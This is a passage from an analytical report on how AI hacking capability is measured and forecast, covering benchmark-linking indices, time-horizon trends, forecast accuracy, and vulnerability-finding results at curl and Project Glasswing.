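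On the new test, Y's log-odds are ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. The formula makes this equal to C_Y − D, where D is the new test's difficulty, so

D = 1.386 + 1.386 ≈ 2.77

Z scored 70% on the new test, which is log-odds of 0.85, so its capability on the same scale is 2.77 + 0.85 = 3.62. A model that capable should score about 97% on the old test, which is consistent with Z solving all 50 tasks.

Z could not have supplied the estimate of D, because the log-odds of its perfect old score are infinite. Allowing for chance, a model that solves 50 out of 50 probably has a true success rate of at least 94%, which puts its capability at 2.78 or higher. Subtracting 0.85 gives a difficulty of at least 1.9 for the new test. X solved nothing on the new test, so its true success rate there is probably no higher than 6%. Given its capability of −0.41, that implies a difficulty of at least 2.4. Both results are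 minimums, and the new test could be many times harder. Only Y, which scored in the middle range on both tests, puts an upper limit on the difficulty.

Even Y gives only a rough estimate of D. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of D is about 0.5, so D could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.8. A model that scores 50% on the new test might then score anywhere from 86% to 98% on the old one. Running several models like Y would narrow this range.

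The example also assumes that the new test has a slope of 1. Y's scores alone aren't enough to calculate the slope, because one model's scores can't determine two unknowns. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put D at 2.08 and Z's capability at 2.50. Z would then have an expected score of 92% on the old test and only about a 2% chance of solving all 50 tasks. Z's perfect score is therefore some evidence against a slope of 2, though it can't provide an estimate on its own.

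*A benchmark is a sensor* examines how precisely a single score locates a model on the index when scores contain a fixed amount of noise. Near a score p, a small gain in capability raises the score by α·p(1 − p) times as much, where α is the slope. If α is 1, an error of two percentage points in the score shifts the estimated capability by about 0.08 when the model scores 50%, and by about 1.0 when it scores 98%.

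Epoch AI includes a model in the current general index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. It also replaces scores of exactly 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%, because the statistical distribution it uses can't produce those exact values.

These rules don't fully solve the problem that most models score near zero on new tests. A zero is consistent with any difficulty above a certain point, but fits slightly better the harder the test is assumed to be. For this reason, Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high. A model that scores 50% on a new test gets a capability estimate equal to the test's estimated difficulty, so overestimating the difficulty also overestimates the model's capability.

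### Epoch AI's hacking index

In June 2026 Epoch AI used a modified version of the method to combine about fifteen sources of hacking scores into a Cyber-ECI. The sources include AISI's CTF suites and ranges, Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench. One source, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, tests defence by having models write rules to detect attacks. The scores come from system cards, leaderboards and published charts, so scaffolds and budgets vary.

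Before fitting, Epoch AI rescaled the CyberGym and ExploitGym scores to its estimated maximums of 95% and 65%. The choice of maximum matters most for models that score close to it. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%, a gap of 0.54 in log-odds before rescaling. With a maximum of 95% the gap is 0.67, and with a maximum of 90% it would be 0.94. If the true maximum is below 95%, the index understates Mythos Preview's lead on this test.

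The number of attempts also varies between sources. Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitGym scores are pass@1, SCONE-bench scores are pass@8, OpenAI's CTF scores are pass@12, and scores on OpenAI's ranges are pass@16. Epoch AI lists these settings but describes no correction for them. A correction may not be needed where every model gets the same number of attempts on a given test, because extra attempts make the test easier for all of them and the fit can assign it a lower difficulty. But if one model gets more attempts than another on the same test, the fit will overestimate its capability relative to the other's.

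On the resulting index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The two intervals overlap, so they don't prove that Mythos Preview was further ahead. But both leads were estimated from the same trend line and many of the same tests, so an error in those would tend to shift both in the same direction. The difference between the models may therefore be more certain than the overlap suggests. Mythos Preview's much better results on ExploitBench also support the view that it was further ahead.

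*The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues instead that the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 follow a longstanding trend rather than an unexpected jump. Neither of Epoch AI's intervals includes zero, which counts against this claim, and AISI also found both models well above its earlier trends in the length of tasks they can complete. The Forum's members have an interest in seeming predictable, but the disagreement may also come from the choice of trend.

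### Which tests produced the jump

Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from large gains on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Cybench and CyberGym could add little to the estimate of that lead because Mythos Preview scored so close to the maximum on both that they mainly set a minimum for its capability, as the old test did for Z. Epoch AI gives Mythos Preview 100% on SCONE-bench, so that test has the same limitation.

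The size of the jump therefore depends mostly on ExploitGym, ExploitBench and the ranges, which don't link the generations equally well. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both solved under 2% of ExploitGym's tasks, which puts them on the flat part of the curve, where scores barely change with ability. If the fit overestimated ExploitGym's difficulty as a result, it also overestimated the ability of the models that did well there.

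ExploitBench is a better link because it gives partial credit, so weaker models score well above zero. AISI's step counts help for the same reason. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps in The Last Ones on average, and a test measures a model's ability most precisely when the model scores 50%. If Epoch AI had counted only complete runs, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, which would have given only an upper bound on its ability.

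The index leaves out Mythos Preview's complete runs of Cooling Tower because AISI did not publish the average number of steps. Including them would probably have increased the model's lead.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a later version of the hacking index. Epoch AI adds 34 hacking benchmarks to the general pool, fits all the benchmarks together, and then re-estimates each model's capability from the hacking scores alone. It scales the results to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The hacking index can therefore show a sudden jump by one model, but not whether hacking ability has been growing faster than, for example, mathematical ability.

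### Is one number enough?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. They use one because it is the simplest assumption, and they wanted to see whether it would work. If the assumption holds and all slopes are positive, a more capable model should score higher than a less capable one on every test, apart from chance. Evaluators can check this by looking for tests that clearly rank models in different orders, which would count against the assumption. Average scores can still differ widely between tests, because some tests may simply be harder.

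Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, report success rates of about 70% on questions about security, 20–40% in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time, and 22% on robotics challenges. They conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend, which would count against a single scale. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if all three tests measured one ability and differed only in difficulty. Their finding that the right pairing of model and scaffold can change contest results by up to 2.6 times is stronger evidence against a single scale, because it suggests that the ranking of models could depend on the scaffold. The researchers work at Alias Robotics, a robot security company, so they have a commercial reason to recommend broader testing.

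The strongest support for a single scale comes from studies that look for a common factor, meaning one number per model that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 23 tasks from eight security benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 95% of the variation. But the tasks were mostly written questions, and the models ranged from small specialised ones to GPT-5.4. With such a wide range, a strong common factor could appear because the weak models did badly on everything, even if the best models ranked differently from task to task.

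The order of the models varied between tasks. Berriche and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the number of model pairs that two tasks rank the same way minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs. In two comparisons of very similar tasks, τ was only 0.29 and 0.24. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, 0.29 means that the tasks agreed on 29 pairs and disagreed on 16. Berriche and colleagues attribute this largely to incompatible scoring rules, such as giving partial credit in one task but not the other. When they standardised prompts, scoring and other settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Rankings can therefore differ because evaluators run tests differently as well as because the tests measure different abilities, and both affect an index built from published scores.

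Studies of general benchmarks also find a common factor, but models with strong general ability can still differ in particular skills. The common factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for 90% among 19 models on five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The second study also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier study that found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The correlation was 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, and 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling.

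Ho and colleagues report that another analysis of almost the same data needed a second component, which its author called "Claudiness", for models that are good at programming but weak at vision and mathematics. Hacking relies heavily on programming, so two models with the same general index value could easily differ in hacking ability.

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough check on whether general capability fully determines hacking ability. If it did, the lag should be about the same on the general index and the hacking index. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind on the general index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the hacking index, reached the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.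 The two figures cover different models and periods, though, so some of the difference may have other causes.

AISI's tests suggest a division within hacking too. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's 70 narrow tasks but placed below the older Sonnet 4.5 on the range The Last Ones. Opus 4.5 clearly beat Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench. If it also beats Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's narrow tasks, then DeepSeek ranks above Sonnet 4.5 on those tasks and below it on the range, which could happen on a single scale only by chance. GLM-5.2 also placed lower on the range than on the narrow tasks. AISI gives the range results less weight because they come from fewer scenarios. It also can't tell whether a model fails there because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep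 to a plan for long enough, so any separate ability the range measures may not be specific to hacking.

### Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities

An attacker needs to find a vulnerability and then exploit it, and the two skills might improve at different rates. Epoch AI's index mostly measures exploitation. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so its estimate of 7 months shouldn't be applied to both skills.

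Some evidence suggests that models were already good at finding vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE's claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. It also cites the maintainers of curl, a widely used program library, who reported that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in code that several AI scanners had already checked. Neither example is conclusive. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out is easier than finding it in a large program, and even a much better model would find little in code with few flaws left. Reported vulnerabilities rose at companies that used Mythos Preview, but so did spending on the search, so that rise isn't conclusive either.

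Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test is probably the closest to a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, although it also gives credit for exploiting them. Mythos Preview crashed the program in 76.7% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, the two models scored 29.2% and 16.6%. The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 on both tests, which is consistent with both measuring a single ability with equal slopes. But CyScenarioBench has only ten scenarios, and two models are too few to show whether the tests would rank a larger group in the same order.

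On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 grows from 1.6 in log-odds for triggering a flaw to 3.4 for taking over execution. Exploitation may be a partly separate skill at which Mythos Preview is unusually good. Alternatively, the later stages may have steeper slopes, since in the formula, the gap between two models equals the slope times the difference in their capabilities. The 3.4 figure is also very uncertain, because GPT-5.5 took over execution on only one vulnerability.

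Steeper slopes can't explain one of Irregular's results, however. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on its evasion tasks, even though Astra was far ahead on long attack scenarios. A scale with one number per model could fit that result only if the evasion tasks had a slope near zero, which would mean that they hardly separate any models. If they do separate other models, the assumption that one number per model is enough fails for evasion.

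Some evaluators report several scores instead of one. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring scheme that separates capabilities, including planning an operation, so that an evaluator can see which ones a model has shown. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* is a combined ranking, but Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, explains that it consists of two benchmarks, one of which tests only the ability to find vulnerabilities. The index now covers 30 models, up from 18. If enough of them score in the middle range on both benchmarks, the results could show directly whether the models that are best at finding vulnerabilities are also best at attacking networks.

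## Do trends fitted to older tasks forecast later models?

Epoch AI's index compares existing models. To predict what future models can do, forecasters often extend a trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Evaluators already base safety judgements on such trends. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the research non-profit METR aggressively extrapolated its time-horizon trend six months ahead. It concluded that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk for threats such as AI systems that speed up AI research, but warned that it could not rule out a significant break.

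### How evaluators calculate a time horizon

METR introduced the method for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has five steps:

1. Time skilled people on each task, or estimate how long they would need.
2. Run a model on all the tasks and record its successes.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
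4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.
5. Do the same for successive leading models, then fit an exponential curve to their horizons by release date.

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so times of 1, 2 and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. This excludes people who gave up, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR has measured times for 96 of the 162 longer tasks in its current set. The others have only researchers' estimates.

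The curve in the third step has this form, where t is the task's length and h is the model's 50% horizon:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The slope a sets how fast the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. Suppose a is 0.6 and the 50% horizon h is 60 minutes. The chance of success reaches 80% when a(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The task length t is then 60 minutes halved 2.3 times, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. A chart that mixed 50% and 80% horizons would therefore be misleading.

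Ho and colleagues' formula for linking benchmarks has the same form, but they estimated difficulty from the models' own scores. This method estimates it from how long tasks take people, so an evaluator can place a new task on the scale before any model has tried it. The method works only to the extent that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and that models easily complete some tasks that people find hard.

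*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a possible reason why horizons grow exponentially. In a chain of independent steps like the one used earlier for The Last Ones, a model with a 2% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps, and a model with a 1% error rate has the same chance of completing about 69. Halving the error rate thus doubles the horizon, so the horizon grows exponentially if the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals.

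Recovery from errors would break this pattern. With one independent retry at each step, a 2% error rate falls to 0.04%, and the 50% horizon rises from 34 steps to about 1,700. A model that learned to recover could therefore move far above the old trend in a single release.

### AISI's doubling times

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls that figure an estimated upper bound, which allows for faster growth, and says readers should not treat the report as a forecast. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9 over a year instead of 2.8.

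The change may partly reflect which periods AISI covered and how it measured task length. The November report covers progress since early 2023 and relies on experts' estimates of task length. The February trend starts in late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. By May, AISI had timed people on over a third of its tasks and was using expert estimates for the rest.

AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which performed well above both trends. In May it said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. In July it said they were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing.

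To check that no single model determined the February estimate, AISI removed each model in turn and refitted the trend. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate was therefore fairly stable for the models AISI had already tested, but this is little evidence of whether the next model would follow the same curve.

### How far above the trend was Mythos Preview?

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. Mythos Preview followed about 6.3 months later, in early April. Starting from 16 minutes, the two doubling times would give:

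16 × 2^(6.3/8) ≈ 28 minutes

16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) ≈ 41 minutes

AISI's doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months would give a time horizon of 38 to 46 minutes. Yet Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon were really 41 minutes, a rough calculation with the slope of 0.6 used above would give it about a 32% chance of succeeding at an eight-hour task. Its chance of solving six independent tasks of that length would be about 1 in 900, or about 1 in 70 with a gentler slope of 0.4. Mythos Preview was therefore very probably above the trend.

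The size of the lead is much less certain. A model that solves only 61% of similar long tasks would still solve all six about one time in 20, so the result doesn't establish an 80% horizon of eight hours. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so its suite can't show where Mythos Preview's success rate would start to fall on longer tasks.

Mythos Preview's 7-month lead on Epoch AI's index suggests a smaller jump. If each month of lead on the index equals a month of lead on AISI's trend, the 41 minutes become about 2 hours, or 4.6 hours if the lead is 13 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval. This conversion is crude, but a lead measured on six tasks could easily be an overestimate.

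The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 isn't a formal test of the trend. A forecast would start from the fitted curve, but this comparison starts from Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon, which may have been above or below the curve. AISI also didn't say beforehand how far from the curve a new model could be before the trend would count as broken. It describes the curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

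*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the software business, describes a more formal check, which fits METR's trend using only models released before a chosen date and compares the predictions with later results. Following METR's rule, the check leaves out models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours because those measurements are unreliable. This also excludes any model that jumps past the limit, so the check can't detect the largest breaks from the trend.

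### Two studies with different answers

Sean Peters, a software engineer, applied METR's method to hacking in a self-funded hobby project, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025). He tested nine models on five benchmarks, with tasks ranging from one-line terminal commands to Cybench's hacking challenges. The best models had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 5 months across the seven models he counted as state of the art, starting with GPT-2 in 2019.

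Peters and Jack Payne then planned a larger study with more models, repeated runs, professional time estimates and two benchmarks of real vulnerabilities, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, published a study that used the same seven benchmarks. Clark (2026) quotes its main results in *Import AI 452*. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.1 and 3.2 hours respectively, above both of the study's trend lines.

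Peters's trend starts in 2019, so the Lyptus figure to compare with his 5-month doubling time is 9.8 months, nearly twice as long. The later study's 5.7-month figure is closer to his but covers a different period. The two studies also differ on how capable the models were. Extending Peters's trend by eight months, from June 2025 to February 2026, gives a horizon of 18 minutes, a tenth of what Lyptus measured.

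Most of that tenfold gap probably isn't due to unexpected progress. Extending Lyptus's recent trend backward from 3.1 hours gives about 70 minutes for June 2025, whereas Peters found 6 minutes for that month. The true Lyptus figure may have been lower, since the newest models were above the trend. Using a different curve, different tasks or different testing conditions can produce gaps like this even for the same models.

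### The curve

The starting date of the data used to fit a trend can by itself change the forecast substantially. One study gives doubling times of 9.8 and 5.7 months, depending on the starting date. From a horizon of 3.1 hours, the first rate predicts 7.2 hours a year later and the second predicts 13.3. The longer series contains more models, but if progress has accelerated, a single exponential fitted to all of them will underestimate the latest models' horizons. The shorter series follows recent progress more closely, but it has fewer models, so one unusual model affects the fit more.

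A curve can also fit past results well and still miss the next model badly. Peters reports an R² of 0.94, meaning that his curve accounts for 94% of the variation in horizons. But horizons vary so much over the nearly six years that the remaining 6% can include large misses. If he calculated R² on a logarithmic scale, the models' release dates imply that a typical model differs from the curve by a factor of about 2.5. At his doubling time, horizons take more than six months to grow by that much.

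The break AISI found is harder to see in METR's software results. AISI calculated the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon as 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. This small change doesn't show that Mythos Preview was on trend, because one added model can't change a fitted trend much even if it is far above the line. Comparing the new model directly with the old forecast is a better way to look for a break than fitting the trend again.

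### The tasks

Peters estimated most task lengths with help from an AI model. Only Cybench had recorded times, which were the first solve times from the competitions. Lyptus asked ten security professionals to calibrate its estimates. An unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, gives each benchmark's range of task lengths, and these differ sharply from Peters's ranges.

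| Benchmark | Peters | Lyptus |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | 1 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | 4 seconds to 4 minutes | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | 10 seconds to 10 minutes | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
| NYU CTF | 2 minutes to 6 hours | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| Cybench | 2 minutes to 25 hours | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |

Lyptus used 291 tasks, about half as many as Peters, so a different selection may explain some of the changes. Still, most of the ranges moved up, so a model that solved the same puzzles in both studies would have a longer horizon on the Lyptus scale.

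If every task length were wrong by the same factor, all the horizons would be wrong by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. Peters, for example, used first solve times, which came from the fastest team, and also used them as a guide when estimating other CTF times. This would make all the CTF times too short, but it wouldn't necessarily change the trend. When a reader raised the problem, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

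Errors that differ between short and long tasks do change the trend. Peters's tasks run from 1 second to 25 hours, or 16.5 doublings. On the Lyptus scale, the five shared benchmarks run from 5 seconds to 6.8 hours, or 12.3 doublings. If models progressed from the easiest tasks to the hardest in the same number of months on both scales, their doubling time would be about a third longer on the Lyptus scale. This would lengthen Peters's doubling time from 5 months to 6.7, which accounts for a little over a third of the difference between 5 and 9.8 months.

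The oldest models probably explain much of the rest. Peters's trend implies a horizon of about 0.03 seconds for GPT-2 in November 2019, far shorter than his shortest task. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A lower starting point makes the rise to later models steeper, so GPT-2 strongly affects any trend that starts with it, even though it matters little to anyone worried about hacking today.

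Long tasks are also a weak point. AISI has few human completion times for its six longest tasks, and different long tasks might have given noticeably different time horizons.

The mix of tasks can affect doubling times in other fields too. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the length of tasks that models can complete without first writing out their reasoning. Adding tasks with several rounds of action cut the doubling time by around 50 days to 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612 days. A two-year forecast would vary by a factor of about 11 across that interval.

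### The testing conditions

Token budgets can move a horizon as much as a new generation of models does. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. In doublings, the increase is:

log₂(10.5/3.1) ≈ 1.76

At one doubling every 5.7 months, the larger token budget had the same effect as about ten months of progress. If an evaluator gave one model 2 million tokens and gave a model released a year later 10 million, they would see almost twice as many doublings as the trend predicts, even if the models had improved at the usual rate.

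Some of the gain may have come from giving the model a second attempt. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the larger-budget runs as repeats of tasks that the model had failed. Repeating only the failed tasks can add successes but can't remove any, so the horizon would probably have risen somewhat even with the original budget. To isolate the effect of the extra tokens, an evaluator would have to rerun every task with the larger budget or rerun the failed tasks with the original one.

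AISI avoids mixing token budgets by allowing every model 2.5 million tokens per task. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what models can do. Without the limit, though, the newest models succeed on the old tasks so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

The resulting trend describes progress at a fixed token budget, which may be slower than progress for an attacker who can use more tokens. On The Last Ones, newer models gained most from larger budgets. Suppose raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens would not have helped a model from early 2024 but had its full effect on GPT-5.3 Codex. Over two years, doubling every 5.7 months gives 4.2 doublings. Adding the 1.76 doublings from the larger budget makes about 6, or one every 4 months. That rate applies only under these assumptions, but it shows how a fixed budget can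 hide faster growth. Lyptus likewise thought its result suggested it was still underestimating the rate of progress.

### A forecast of Cybench scores

Some forecasters have predicted specific benchmark scores by specific dates, which makes their errors easier to see. In February 2025, when the best published Cybench scores were still low, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how the leading models would do over the next two years.

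They first fit a straight line relating the leading models' release dates to their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fit an S-shaped curve relating those ratings to Cybench scores. When they tested the method on past results from six general benchmarks, its typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. In some of these tests, they forecast only two months ahead.

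Pimpale and colleagues made one forecast for their own simple scaffold, with limits of 50 messages and 2 million tokens, and another for the best scaffolds anyone had reported. They predicted that the simple scaffold would reach 55% in January 2026. We can use Anthropic's published scores to test only the forecast for the best scaffolds, because Anthropic didn't run its models under the simple scaffold's conditions.

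| Forecast for the best scaffolds | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 66% in January 2026 | 82% in November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval of April 2026 to April 2029 | 93% in February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The January forecast was at least 16 points too low. Models passed 90% ten months before the predicted date and two months before the forecast's interval began.

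However, Anthropic left some tasks out, and Opus 4.6 was scored on only 37 of the 40. If the three missing tasks count as failures, its score falls from 93% to 86%, which is below 90%. Counting them as failures is probably too harsh, because Anthropic left out tasks with infrastructure problems. The January forecast fails either way, since Opus 4.5 was scored on 39 tasks and would still have reached 80% if the missing one counted as a failure.

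The forecast was still much better than assuming that scores would stay the same. According to Irregular, Cybench results were fairly flat through late 2024, with most models below 25%. Pimpale and colleagues expected a steep rise, but scores rose even more than they forecast. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they fitted almost all of the forecasts to models from before the shift towards longer reasoning.

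That shift could have caused errors in either step of the method. Longer reasoning may have raised the models' Chatbot Arena ratings faster than the straight line predicted, or it may have helped more with hacking than with the answers people judge on the site. Putting the actual ratings of late-2025 models into the second step would show how much of the error came from each. Grading errors in Cybench also affect the size of the miss. With Anthropic's corrected score of 89% for Opus 4.5, the January miss would be 23 points.

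Pimpale and colleagues also allowed much more room for delay than for early success. Their uncertainty interval for reaching 90% ran from eight months before their best guess to 28 months after it.

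## Do benchmark results predict events outside the test?

Pimpale and colleagues could compare their forecast with Cybench scores that Anthropic later published, but nobody publishes a similar figure for harm. Testing whether a high score predicts intrusions or newly found vulnerabilities means comparing it with events that also depend on who used the model, how hard they tried and what they targeted.

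A convincing check would need an outcome that someone other than the tester measures and that doesn't change because people have heard about the scores. Every model would need similar budgets, scaffolds, targets and human help. The check would also need several models, because scores unrelated to the outcome would still rank three models correctly one time in six, and four models one time in 24. None of the evidence so far meets all these conditions.

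### Vulnerability counts

A vulnerability confirmed by the software's maker usually gets a public catalogue entry called a CVE. Epoch AI counted CVEs for 21 organisations that had used Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for securing important software. The number of CVEs rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

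The count doesn't come from Anthropic, which is a strength. But the organisations' effort also changed, because Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If spending on the search doubled, the organisations found about 80% more flaws per dollar in May than before, but if it quadrupled, they found about 10% fewer. Without the spending figures, we can't tell from the rise whether the model was better at finding flaws than its predecessors.

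There is also no comparison group that used an older model with the same budget. The limited evidence available suggests that other models were also producing a rise. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, lists more than two dozen open-source projects that had seen a similar surge in security reports by late April. curl expected to announce at least six vulnerabilities that month, even though it had not yet received a report from Mythos Preview.

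### What happened at curl

curl runs on more than 20 billion installations, and few programs have had their code checked as thoroughly. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, describes the report he received on 6 May, after someone with access to the model scanned about 178,000 lines of code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counts all four as false positives.) Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

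Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. As Stenberg acknowledges, this meant that Mythos Preview was searching code after the flaws that were easier to find had been fixed. A fair comparison would have required running the older tools again on the same version of the code.

Epoch AI took the result to mean that earlier tools had already found everything Mythos Preview could have found. Whether or not that is right, curl still had many vulnerabilities. A later release fixed 18, a record at the time, according to AISLE, a security company that found six of them. Another release fixed nine. In October, Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that a release would fix 22 more, including one of high severity, a rating curl had given only twice since 2021.

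The total is 49 vulnerabilities in curl, including the one Mythos Preview found. If nearly all of them were already in the code in May, the scan found about 2%. On CyberGym, the same model reproduced 83% of vulnerabilities, but it had a description of each one. The 2% isn't a fair score for the model, because it comes from a single scan, while many people with many tools spent months finding the rest. Still, anyone who used the 83% to predict the share of flaws the model would find in curl would have greatly overestimated it.

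The later finds also show that publicity about a model can increase the number of vulnerabilities found, regardless of what the model itself can do. AISLE says that Stenberg's post about the single finding set off a wave of research into curl.

In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl, that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no vulnerabilities, and that only three vulnerabilities were awaiting the next release. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort says his company, AISLE, found six more within days. AISLE has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells this kind of search, but the next release fixed nine vulnerabilities, which is consistent with the three already waiting plus AISLE's six. AISLE uses models from several developers, so its success suggests that the system around a model, which decides where to look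 and checks the results, can matter as much as the model.

### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability?

In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from a scanning service run by Anthropic. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Yet 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem. The service was therefore right 91% of the time or 11% of the time, depending on whether an ordinary bug counts. (curl had also recently raised its bar for what it calls a low-severity vulnerability.)

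This may help explain why Anthropic's own figures look so much better. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November and judged 94.2% valid. That is close to curl's 91%, but the firms may accept findings that a maintainer would consider only a bug. Reviewers also lowered some of the model's severity ratings. Anthropic's *glasswing initial update* reports that, of 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, reviewers judged 90.6% valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

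Most of the findings have had no outside check. Reviewers had seen about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates listed on the dashboard, and maintainers had patched 629. VulnCheck's *anthropic glasswing receipts* describes the human work of validating, coordinating and fixing as the bottleneck. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to assess its data.

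### Can small models find the same flaws?

AISLE's best-known argument against the importance of Mythos Preview is in Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase the model, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one recovered the whole chain of reasoning for a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

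A model that finds flaws is useful only if it can also tell when code doesn't have them. After a reader raised this, Fort ran the FreeBSD code again with and without the official fix, three times per model on each version. The six models whose results he lists found the flaw in every run on the unfixed code, but they also reported a flaw in the fixed code in 12 of 18 runs. Only one of the six was right in every run on both versions. If one function in 1,000 were flawed and a model made errors at this overall rate, it would correctly flag that function but also wrongly flag about 666 others.

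The models also didn't have to find the relevant function. The essay *are mythos cyber capabilities overstated* objects that AISLE gave the models very detailed context. Fort agrees that his experiments don't show that small models can find and exploit such flaws from start to finish.

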